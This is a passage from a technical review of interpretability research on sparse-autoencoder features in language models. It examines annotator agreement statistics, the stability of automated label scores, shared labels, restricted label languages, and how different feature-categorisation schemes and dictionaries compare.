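Here $p_e$ is how often the annotators would agree if they assigned categories at random but each used every category as often as before. In the example, each annotator calls 6 percent of the features output-promoting, so $p_e = 0.06^2 + 0.94^2 \approx 0.887$. Kappa is then $(0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887)$, or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

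The same raw agreement can produce a much higher kappa. If both annotators had called 46 features output-promoting and 46 not, and had split on the other eight as before, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.84. Rare categories need care because they make chance agreement high. Hu and colleagues classed about 9 percent of their features as reasoning features. Two annotators who each used that category for 9 percent of the features would agree by chance about 84 percent of the time on whether a feature belonged in it.

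Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. This suits categories with no natural order, such as input-token, output-promoting and abstract-concept. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa is more appropriate because it penalises large differences more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of features that one annotator rated $i$ and the other rated $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. In the quadratic version, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 has a weight of 1, and one between 1 and 5 has a weight of 16.

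Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, for ordered or unordered categories, and when some labels are missing. It would suit a dictionary too large for one person to sort, where several annotators each sort a part that overlaps with the others' parts. All three measures require the annotators to use the same categories, so they can't compare two different schemes.

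### Agreement on categories

Liu and colleagues had two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders assess the same 40 features, without seeing each other's answers or the language model's scores. The researchers classified the relation between each feature's input and output sides as Equivalent, Shift or Break. They also rated from 1 to 5 how plausible they found the description of that relation.

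The researchers chose the same relation for 70 percent of the features, and their kappa was 0.576. Liu and colleagues call this substantial, though by a common convention values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate. For the plausibility ratings, the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841.

These two kappas aren't directly comparable, because the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, which the relation labels don't have. But Liu and colleagues also converted the plausibility ratings to pass or fail, counting 4 and 5 as a pass. The researchers agreed on 92.5 percent of these decisions, with an unweighted kappa of 0.826. They therefore agreed more on whether a reading was plausible than on which kind it was.

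The size of this difference is uncertain. With only 40 features, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.2, by a rough calculation. The sample also deliberately included descriptions that the language model had given low, middle and high scores. Clear successes and failures are easy to rate, so the researchers would probably have agreed less on plausibility if all the descriptions had been fairly good.

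We can also infer from the published figures something about how the researchers disagreed on relations. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives a $p_e$ of about 0.29. If two annotators use three categories in the same proportions, their expected chance agreement is at least a third, so the researchers must have used the categories in different proportions. Perhaps one often chose Equivalent where the other chose Shift. That would be easier to fix than random disagreement, since a clearer rule for where Equivalent ends might remove much of it.

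*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao et al., 2026) reports higher agreement, but its annotators had help. The paper studies whether language models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. In one task, a model read 26 statements about one community of animals and 13 about another, then chose a teammate from one of the two communities. The ratio of good to bad behaviour was the same in both, but all nine models tested usually chose from the community with 26 statements.

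To look for a cause, Mai and colleagues sorted sparse-autoencoder features into categories such as positive behaviour and negative behaviour. They measured how each category's total activation changed when they added a reminder that only proportions matter. Total activation for negative behaviour rose by 9.0 to 16.7 percent in the three models they examined. This result depends on which features they put in that category.

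Two experts assigned the categories independently and agreed on 84.2 percent of the features, with a kappa of 0.79. A third expert settled the disagreements. But GPT-4o had first suggested candidate categories for each feature, and both experts used its suggestions as a reference.

Shared suggestions can inflate agreement. Suppose two annotators would agree on 60 percent of features without help. If each accepts the suggested category without further thought for a random half of the features, both accept it on a quarter of them and automatically agree. If they still agree on 60 percent of the rest, their total agreement rises to 70 percent, although neither has become a better judge.

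Kappa doesn't correct for this, because $p_e$ is calculated only from how often each annotator uses each category, as if they chose independently. Two experts who accepted every suggestion would have a kappa of 1 even if every suggestion were wrong. Mai and colleagues' experts may have accepted good suggestions for good reasons, but 0.79 is probably an upper estimate of how well they would have agreed without them. Withholding the suggestions for some of the features would show how much difference they made.

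Shi and colleagues compared human annotators with GPT-4o on 100 features from their own autoencoder. They report that the humans and GPT-4o classed nearly identical shares of the features as low-level, high-level and undiscernible, which they interpret as strong agreement on categories.

Two annotators can put the same share of features in each category without putting the same features there. Suppose that people and GPT-4o each label 100 features, and both call 50 low-level, 40 high-level and 10 undiscernible. If GPT-4o puts the 50 features that people call low-level in the other two categories, the totals match but the two disagree about every feature. Assigning categories at random in these proportions would produce 42 percent agreement on average.

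The comparison rules out a large systematic bias. If GPT-4o had called 70 features low-level and people only 50, they would have disagreed about at least 20. Matching totals may be enough for someone who only wants to know how many features of each kind a dictionary contains, but not for using the category of a particular feature, for example in an attribution graph.

Shi and colleagues did compare the two sides' interpretability scores feature by feature. Most scores differed by less than two points on the five-point scale. However, GPT-4o's average score for features from this autoencoder was above 4.4, so at least 70 percent of its scores must have been 4 or 5. Another annotator who gave mostly 4s and 5s would usually have been within a point of GPT-4o's score, even without looking at the features.

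### Agreement on predicted activations and between judges

Agreement is much higher in studies where annotators predict when a feature will be active instead of deciding which kind of feature it is. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method to reduce feature splitting and absorption, and uses GPT-5-mini to help score the resulting features. Three people repeated the scoring procedure on 30 features to check GPT-5-mini's judgements. Each person read 15 texts that activate a feature, wrote a one-sentence description and predicted which of 15 other texts would activate it. On average, their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 percent of the time.

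This agreement is between each person and the model, not among the three people, and it is well above chance. In the published example, the feature responds to words for round shapes, and 5 of the 15 new texts contain such a word. If that share is typical, chance agreement would be about 56 percent and kappa about 0.94.

But people can predict the same activations and still disagree about a feature's category. Feature 74108 in Gemma-2-2B is active just before words that name or describe a capital. Two annotators could notice this and make identical predictions even if one classed it as an output-promoting feature and the other as an abstract-concept feature. The 97.3 percent therefore doesn't conflict with the much lower agreement on relations in Liu and colleagues' study.

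Agreement was also lower when Jin and colleagues compared scores for whole features, where a feature's score is the share of correct predictions. The correlation between the human scores and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people. With 15 predictions per feature, one different answer changes the score by almost seven percentage points, which is enough to reorder features if most of them score highly.

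Other checks compare the scores of two language models. Liu and colleagues scored their descriptions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then again with GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same evidence and rules. The two models' pass decisions matched 87.1 percent of the time for output descriptions and 80.4 percent of the time for the connection between a feature's input and output sides.

These percentages are hard to interpret without kappas. By DeepSeek's scores, at least 80 percent of the features passed the test for a connection. If GPT-5.6 Sol passed the same share, chance alone would produce at least 68 percent agreement, and kappa would be no higher than about 0.39. DeepSeek's pass decisions agreed with the two human researchers' more often, 95.0 and 92.5 percent of the time, but that comparison used the smaller sample, which was chosen to include low, middle and high scores.

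Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o to rate 75 features from three autoencoders, from 1 to 5, for how clearly each feature's strongest example texts shared a theme. The judges weren't told which autoencoder each feature came from. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.74, which measures how similarly they ranked the features. The correlation would be perfect even if one judge always rated features one point lower than the other. The ratings also cover only how coherent a feature looks, so two judges could both give a feature a 5 and disagree about whether it detects an input or promotes an output.

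Agreement between language models may partly come from shared tendencies, especially if the models come from the same company. Jin and colleagues rescored their features with GPT-5, and the scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of autoencoder. The results therefore probably don't depend on which of the two models scores the features, but both models could still make the same mistakes.

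### How the scoring procedure changes the result

A label's score also depends on choices unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They compared each feature's scores when they changed the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the language model that wrote the label, or the wording of the label.

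They scored labels in four ways. Simulation, the common test, uses the label to predict a feature's activity on each token. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that fit the label. Purity measures whether the feature's strong activations occur only on texts that fit the label.

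To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is how much the same feature's score varies when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means each feature keeps roughly the same score, while a value near 0 means the score depends far more on the procedure than on the feature. The estimate can fall slightly below zero. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

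| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

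Paraphrasing a label made little difference to which features scored well, except in fuzzing. Drawing new examples from the same texts made a very large difference. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59 percent of the total variance in scores, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7 percent. Someone who compared two types of autoencoder using a single draw could easily mistake an effect of the draw for a difference in quality.

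Average scores can be stable even when the top-scoring features change. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. But for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one collection overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. If researchers sort only the features with high-scoring labels, a new collection of texts could give them a different set of features to sort.

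Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a feature for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia. However, scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text, so specialisation is a less likely explanation there.

Categories may be more stable than these scores, since the labels stayed close in meaning, by automatic measures of similarity, even when their scores changed a lot. But annotators also base their choice of category on a sample of example texts. Mai and colleagues' two experts worked from the same evidence for each feature, so their kappa doesn't show whether different examples would have led them to different categories. A stronger test would give each annotator a separate sample.

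### One label for many features

Even a label that everyone accepts may not identify a particular feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labeled by hand in an earlier study of circuits in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. These features have 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" alone covers 101 features, and 82.1 percent of the features share their label with at least one other. McCann's separate counts for the two models add up to 746, not 722, after one duplicate is removed, so the percentages may be slightly off.

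McCann also calculates how much uncertainty remains once someone knows the label. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ the number that have label $a$, the average remaining uncertainty in bits is

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

For this collection, it is 2.85 bits, the same as choosing among about seven equally likely features. Picking one of the 722 features without any label would take about 9.5 bits.

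The usual scores can't reveal this problem, because "plural nouns" may predict activity well for many of the 101 features. McCann proposes testing whether a label also distinguishes a feature from its neighbours, the features with the most similar activity. A language model would compare a text that activates only the feature with a text that activates only a neighbour, and pick the one that fits the label better. If the label described both features equally well, the model would be right about half the time. McCann has not tried this on real features, and estimates that it would take roughly 32 times as much judging as an ordinary score.

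An easier proposal is to divide a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share it. This seems too harsh, because the score for "plural nouns" would fall by a factor of 101 even if the label were correct every time. A model may also have features in several layers that do the same job, and then a shared label is informative. McCann acknowledges that some collisions may be harmless in this way.

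The collection probably has more shared labels than a random sample of features would, because nearly all of its most common labels concern grammatical number or gender. But McCann counts only identical wording as a match. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms", which together cover 41 features, therefore count as three labels, although they appear to describe the same thing.

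A shared label can also hide a difference in category. Marks and colleagues added notes to some of the "plural nouns" features. Some notes describe the input side, such as the feature being active in algebra text, while others describe the output side, such as the feature predicting words like "are" and "were".

### A stricter language for labels

If part of the problem is loose wording, one remedy is to restrict how annotators can write labels. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a small formal language, inspired by the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements:

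- A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color".
- A lexeme matches any form of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches anything in a category of meaning, such as "red", "orange" and "blue" for colours.

Annotators can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or limit it to a context. For example, a colour field limited to political contexts would match "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple". The language would also separate the two meanings of the label "Texas" by using a symbol for the word and a field for any mention of the state.

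Boggust and colleagues tested whether writing labels as semantic regexes makes them more consistent. They had GPT-4o mini describe features of GPT-2 small five times each, using a different random sample of activating texts each time. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 and 0.0 percent for descriptions from two common methods that use ordinary language. Across several tests on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, the semantic regexes were about as accurate as the ordinary descriptions.

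Any restricted language should produce some of this improvement in consistency, just as annotators agree more often by chance when they have fewer categories. A language with only one label would be perfectly consistent but useless, so the accuracy tests matter too. They suggest that the restriction didn't remove much useful detail. Even so, about two-thirds of the comparisons still produced different descriptions of the same feature.

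The 0.0 percent figure also complicates McCann's prediction that automated labels will collide at least as often as human ones. A method that never describes a feature the same way twice will rarely give two features identical labels, even when they do the same thing. Counting exact matches would then make the labels look more distinctive than they are.

More consistent wording can increase collisions, which Boggust and colleagues see as an advantage. Two Gemma-2-2B features from different layers are both active on "Advertisement". Their ordinary-language labels are "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but their semantic regexes are identical. The shared regex helps someone group features with the same role into a supernode, but someone who wants to steer with one of them can't tell from the label which feature to change. Recording the layer and feature number alongside the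 label would serve both purposes.

Semantic regexes describe only the text that activates a feature. They have no element for the tokens a feature promotes or suppresses, so they can't record what a "say Austin" feature does to the output.

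## Whether different schemes sort the same features alike

Kappa requires shared categories, so it can't show whether the features Anthropic calls abstract are the ones Birardi and Paulo call Semantic-Concept. To compare two schemes, researchers have to ignore the category names and look at which features each scheme groups together.

### Three degrees of compatibility

At best, two schemes sort features into the same groups and differ only in the groups' names. A reader could then translate between them with a short list of equivalent terms.

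In a weaker case, one scheme refines the other, meaning each of its categories fits inside a single category of the coarser scheme. A reader can then translate from the finer scheme to the coarser one but not back. For example, Hu and colleagues' output, simple input and abstract input features all fit inside their reasoning category.

If neither scheme refines the other, each groups together some features that the other separates. Translating categories in either direction then requires going back to the evidence about each feature.

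A table of counts shows which case applies. Its rows are the categories of one scheme, its columns are the categories of the other, and each cell contains the number of features in both. If the groups are the same, every row and every column has exactly one nonzero cell. If the row scheme refines the column scheme, every row still has exactly one nonzero cell, but some columns have more than one. Annotators make mistakes, so real tables will only come close to these patterns.

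### One feature under several schemes

Suppose a feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on "tourism", "tourist" and "tourists" and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". Liu and colleagues would probably call it a Shift, because tourism and the names of holiday destinations are connected but are not the same concept. Other schemes would place it as follows:

| Scheme | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input, abstract, output (Ameisen and colleagues) | Input or output | It meets both definitions, and no rule says which one matters more |
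| Four roles (Birardi and Paulo) | Semantic-Dictionary or Semantic-Concept | It peaks on content words, so it can't be Say-X |
| Input and output scores (Arad and colleagues) | Output, if amplifying it works | The words that activate it are not among those it promotes, so its input score is zero |
| Low-level, high-level, undiscernible (Shi and colleagues) | Low-level | It resembles their feature for the Olympics |
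| Seven subject clusters (Chopra) | Collateral | Tourism has little to do with an assistant's abilities |

Patel and colleagues give GPT-5 mini instructions that could support either label for the tourism feature. They define an output feature as one that consistently promotes a specific next token or category, which fits this feature. But they also tell annotators to treat a feature active on content words as standing for the concept itself, and to use "say" sparingly. GPT-5 mini would therefore probably choose "tourism" over "say Malibu".

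Two schemes could give a feature different category names and still group features the same way, so testing whether they are compatible takes at least two more features. One hypothetical feature is a plain detector that is active on the same tourism words but promotes nothing in particular. Another is a late-layer feature that is active on "is" and "the" and promotes holiday destinations. Birardi and Paulo's rules would put the tourism feature with the detector and class the late-layer feature as Say-X. An annotator who followed Ameisen and colleagues and judged the tourism feature by its effect would put it with the late-layer feature and leave the detector on its own. The two schemes would therefore group the three features in incompatible ways, although both have a category for features that promote an answer.

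### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index measures how similarly two schemes group the same items, whatever they call the groups. It counts pairs of items. Let $N$ be the number of all possible pairs, $A$ the number that share a category under one scheme, $B$ the number that share a category under the other, and $T$ the number that do so under both. The index is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{T - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{N}$$

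where $E$ is the value of $T$ to expect if someone dealt the items out at random into categories of the same sizes. An index of 1 means identical groups, and 0 means no more similarity than chance.

Take six features. One scheme sorts them into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and the other into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. There are 15 possible pairs, so $N = 15$. The first scheme puts 6 pairs together and the second puts 3 together. Only two pairs, 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, are together under both. Chance alone would give $E = 6 \times 3 / 15 = 1.2$, so the index is

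$$\frac{2 - 1.2}{4.5 - 1.2} \approx 0.24$$

Without the correction for chance, the schemes would look much more alike. They sort 10 of the 15 pairs the same way, but 8 of those are pairs whose members both schemes put in different categories.

The index doesn't show which kind of mismatch lowered it. If the second scheme had instead sorted the features into {1,2}, {3}, {4}, {5} and {6}, it would be a perfect refinement of {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, but the index would fall to 0.19, below its value for the two schemes that cut across each other. A simple extra check is to take the pairs that the finer scheme groups together and count how many the coarser scheme also groups together. The coarser scheme keeps all of them together in the perfect refinement and two out of three in the original example.

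### Roles and clusters

Birardi and Paulo used the index to check whether their four roles match groups a computer finds without their rules. They pooled about 8,000 features from their four sets of prompts, described each by six measurements and put the measurements on a common scale. Then they ran several clustering methods, which group features with similar measurements.

None of the three methods used to estimate the number of groups favoured four. One that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones found 13, one that keeps merging the most similar groups favoured 8, and one that treats the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds favoured 10. This disagreement is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as the true number of kinds. The mixture method, for instance, needs several clouds to cover one irregularly shaped group, so it can count one group as several.

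When Birardi and Paulo used a standard method to form exactly four clusters, the index between those clusters and their four roles was 0.51. With about ten clusters from the mixture method, it was 0.62. They conclude that the four roles are a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

The index of 0.51 for four clusters shows a real mismatch with the four roles. When two schemes have the same number of categories, one can fit inside the other only if they are identical, so here some clusters must mix features from different roles, and some roles must be split between clusters. The 0.62 for ten clusters is harder to interpret. If four equally large roles each split into two equal clusters, the index would be about 0.6 even though every cluster fitted inside a role. The ten clusters might therefore fit almost perfectly inside the four roles, or some might mix features from different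 roles. A table counting the features in each combination of cluster and role would show which is true.

Agreement also varied with the subject of the prompts. With four clusters, the index was 0.60 for products, 0.50 for books, 0.35 for US states and 0.24 for paintings. Birardi and Paulo developed their method on the state prompts, so agreement should have been highest for states if they had simply fitted the roles to their first examples. They attribute the low value for states to the many fallback Semantic-Dictionary features in that set, which seem to contain two different populations.

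Some agreement was inevitable, because the clusters and the rules use the same measurements. Dividing people into tall and short at 170 centimetres and then clustering them by height would also produce a good match. The analysis supports the conclusion that the rules follow patterns in these measurements rather than dividing them arbitrarily, but it can't establish that the roles are natural kinds of feature in the model. The measurements don't include which tokens a feature promotes, so the tourism feature and the plain detector could have identical values. A more independent test would cluster the features by their effects and compare those clusters with the roles.

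### Grouping by causes and effects

ADAG, the system by Arora and colleagues, does take effects into account. For each neuron on each prompt, it estimates how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the scores of the likeliest next tokens. If $a$ is the similarity between two neurons' causes and $c$ the similarity between their effects, their overall similarity on that prompt is

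$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

with any negative value of $a$ or $c$ set to zero. ADAG averages $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons appear. For two neurons with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. A neuron that behaved like the tourism feature would therefore join only neurons that resembled it on both sides.

ADAG then divides the neurons into however many groups the researchers choose. On prompts about state capitals, Arora and colleagues measured how distinct the groups were with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when items are hardly closer to their own group than to the next closest one. The score was 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64. One variant of the method reached 0.27 for 64 groups, but its groups were very unequal in size and more often mixed neurons with opposing effects. So even with information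 about both sides, the neurons don't fall into sharply separate groups, and the choice of method depends on what researchers want from the groups.

Arora and colleagues also had the eight hand-made groups that they used to test descriptions for the Dallas circuit in the same model. They did not check whether ADAG puts the same neurons together as those groups do.

The names suggest that neither set of groups refines the other. The human groups separate "Dallas" from "Texas", while ADAG has a single "Dallas Texas" group. ADAG, however, has "capital city first token" and "capital city initiation", which would probably both fit under the human group "say a capital". It also has a group for neurons that suppress southern capitals, and no human group has a similar name. But names are weak evidence, because a language model wrote ADAG's, and ADAG formed its groups from many prompts, not only the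 one about Dallas. Calculating the index for the neurons that appear in both sets would give a much better answer.

### Equally interpretable groups

Patel and colleagues compared feature groups made by people with automatic ones more directly, using 15 attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had already annotated. Their pipeline gives GPT-5 mini short descriptions of the features and asks it to sort them into groups called supernodes. They then tested how interpretable both sets of supernodes were. In the feature test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to find its one member among ten features. In the text test, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate the supernode's members.

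| Supernodes | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph | Supernodes per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The human and automatic supernodes did about equally well on the text test, but the automatic ones did better on the feature test. With two other language models as judges, the rankings on the feature test were similar, and there was again little difference on the text test.

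GPT-5 mini's advantage on the feature test may be weak evidence about the quality of the human groups. The test drew its wrong options from features that the annotator had left ungrouped. People grouped only about 34 of several hundred features, so some of the wrong options probably belonged in one of their supernodes. GPT-5 mini had considered every feature in the full run, so the ones it left ungrouped were more likely to be irrelevant and easy to rule out. It had also sorted the features using the same kind of description that the test used, whereas people could look at the graph itself.

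Two groupings can also be equally interpretable but put very different features together. For example, one annotator might group features for Texas law, Texas cities, California law and California cities by state, while another groups them by topic. Every group is easy to describe and would pass both tests, but no two features share a group under both schemes. The adjusted Rand index is −0.5, which is worse than chance.

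Patel and colleagues' examples show milder differences of this kind. On a prompt about countries and their languages ("Mexico:Spanish :: US:"), GPT-5 mini made separate supernodes for countries, nationality adjectives and names of languages, while the human annotator used broader ones. On one of two prompts about which season follows spring, GPT-5 mini made a "say summer" supernode where the human had a general one for seasons and times of year. The automatic groups seem finer in both cases, but a few published examples can't show whether that holds for all the features in a graph.

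High scores don't guarantee that the groups reveal how the model works, either. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems and asked a language model to classify the names of the 1,885 supernodes it produced. Only 12 of the names referred to a step in the arithmetic, and most of the others referred to digits and symbols in the prompt. In a sample of 20 of the resulting graphs, the supernodes still scored 87 percent on the feature test and 70 percent on the text test. They conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it shows anything meaningful.

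Directly measuring whether two annotators group the same features together would require deciding how to treat ungrouped features. Suppose both annotators sort the same ten of 100 features into two groups of five and leave the other 90 ungrouped. Each of the first annotator's groups shares three features with one of the second annotator's groups and two with the other. The adjusted Rand index is 0.98 if "ungrouped" counts as a category, but −0.08 if only the ten sorted features are included. On the Dallas prompt, a human annotator had placed 21 features in named supernodes, while Birardi and Paulo's pipeline placed 458, so the result could depend on how ungrouped features are counted.

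### Different dictionaries, different features

Two groups often have different features to sort, contrary to the assumption behind the comparisons so far. Patel and colleagues and Birardi and Paulo both study the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, but Patel's group takes its features from transcoders that each cover a single layer, while Birardi and Paulo use a cross-layer transcoder. Changing the units being sorted can change the result even when the sorting method stays the same. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on the model's neurons instead of transcoder features, it grouped 21.6 percent of the neurons, compared with 60.2 percent of the features. For a prompt about Burlington, the "Vermont" supernode disappeared with neurons.

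Two dictionaries can differ even if researchers train them in the same way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other and measured how similar their directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30 percent.

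The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more training runs were added. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which texts would activate it. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

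Larger dictionaries don't solve the problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others mostly repeated what it already contained, and some of those resembled several of its features at once, as if the larger dictionary had merged them.

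Leask and colleagues explain the merging with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A large one might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards few active features, so it favours the nine combined features. In a test on real features, a second autoencoder broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

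Feature merging makes schemes harder to compare than feature splitting does. When "US states" splits into one feature for each state, the new features all fit inside the old one, so the larger dictionary refines the smaller one. When "blue" and "square" merge into "blue square", the new feature fits equally well under either old one, so neither dictionary refines the other, even before anyone assigns features to categories. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

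More recent results are less discouraging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often each feature reappears in new training runs. In Gemma-2 2B, depending on the layer and dictionary size, 48 to 68 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and only 0.5 to 4 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. GPT-2's features were less stable. In the main experiment, with 96 dictionaries for one GPT-2 layer, about 52 percent of features nearly always reappeared and 10 percent almost never did. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent.

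These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions and studied a different part of the model. Both studies also used a generous similarity threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two directions. That is far closer than two random directions would normally be, but matched features could still differ in meaning.

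Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features matter less, since removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. An attribution graph keeps only the most influential features, so it may contain relatively few unstable ones. However, the experiments used sparse autoencoders, not the transcoders behind most graphs.

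Unstable features are also spread unevenly across categories. Many respond to fragments of words, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 percent of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent for unstable features and 32.0 percent for stable ones. So if two groups trained their own dictionaries, their input-token features would probably differ more than their features for phrases and grammatical constructions.

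Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, which don't reappear from run to run, together cover much the same region of the model's activations in every run. They may fail to reappear because two dictionaries can describe that region with different sets of directions. Researchers could then match whole regions where they can't match single features. But existing schemes sort features one at a time, so they would need new categories for regions.

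### Sorting one shared set

None of these studies had several teams sort the same features, each with its own scheme. Birardi and Paulo compared their supernodes mainly with random groups because, they write, the field has no standard method of clustering features.

A study with several teams would need a public dictionary in which every feature has a fixed number. The sample should include many features from the middle layers and many whose inputs differ in meaning from their effects, since schemes are most likely to disagree about those. Every team should receive the same activating texts, promoted tokens and graph connections.

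At least two people should apply each scheme independently. If two people used Anthropic's scheme and their sortings had an index of only 0.5, then an index of 0.5 between that scheme and another would be about the best to expect.

Comparisons of schemes should also use the same prompts, because even one scheme can sort a feature differently on different prompts. When the same feature appeared in the graphs for two US states, Birardi and Paulo's pipeline put it in the same supernode 76.6 percent of the time. In another 16.2 percent of cases, the feature changed supernodes in a way that suited the new prompt, for instance from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". In the remaining cases, about 7 percent, the change made no clear sense. For books, this share was 39.7 percent, which Birardi and Paulo attribute largely to trouble matching literary names.

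Much of this would be inexpensive, because Birardi and Paulo's rules need no annotators and Patel and colleagues' pipeline costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. Human annotation would be the main expense. At one to two hours per graph, two people applying each of three schemes to the 15 annotated graphs would need 90 to 180 hours.

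## How the choice of categories affects explanations of circuits

Even without such a study, a reader can follow the Dallas prompt through the existing pipelines and see where a choice of category changes the diagram. Some conclusions that researchers draw from these diagrams result from the choice of categories, while others hold up when researchers intervene on the model.

### From the graph to a story

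The pipelines first select the features with the most influence on the output, mostly regardless of category, but categories matter after that. Birardi and Paulo exclude every Review feature, however influential. Patel and colleagues first show GPT-5 mini the 50 most influential features and ask it to form groups. GPT-5 mini then gets the rest in batches and has to put each feature in an existing group or leave it ungrouped, creating new groups only in rare cases. The most influential features therefore determine the categories for all the others, and a concept spread across many weaker features may never get its own category.

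Researchers also have to decide which features to group into a supernode. Arora and colleagues write that it is unclear in advance what makes a good supernode. They chose criteria to suit their intended uses: members should have similar roles, groups should not be very unequal in size, and members should not have opposing effects on the output. These criteria are sensible for steering a model with a supernode. But a model's mechanisms don't have to be similar in size, so evenly sized supernodes in an ADAG diagram are a result of the method rather than evidence about the model.

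Probe prompting then takes names from words in the probes, so a concept that is missing from the probes can't appear in the diagram. For example, Birardi's pipeline renamed a layer-1 feature from its automated label, "AssemblyCulture", to "(texas) related". He supports the new name with the feature's top activating text, a Texas government document that mentions both Texas and Austin. One document is weak evidence, since a feature for government documents in general would also be active on it.

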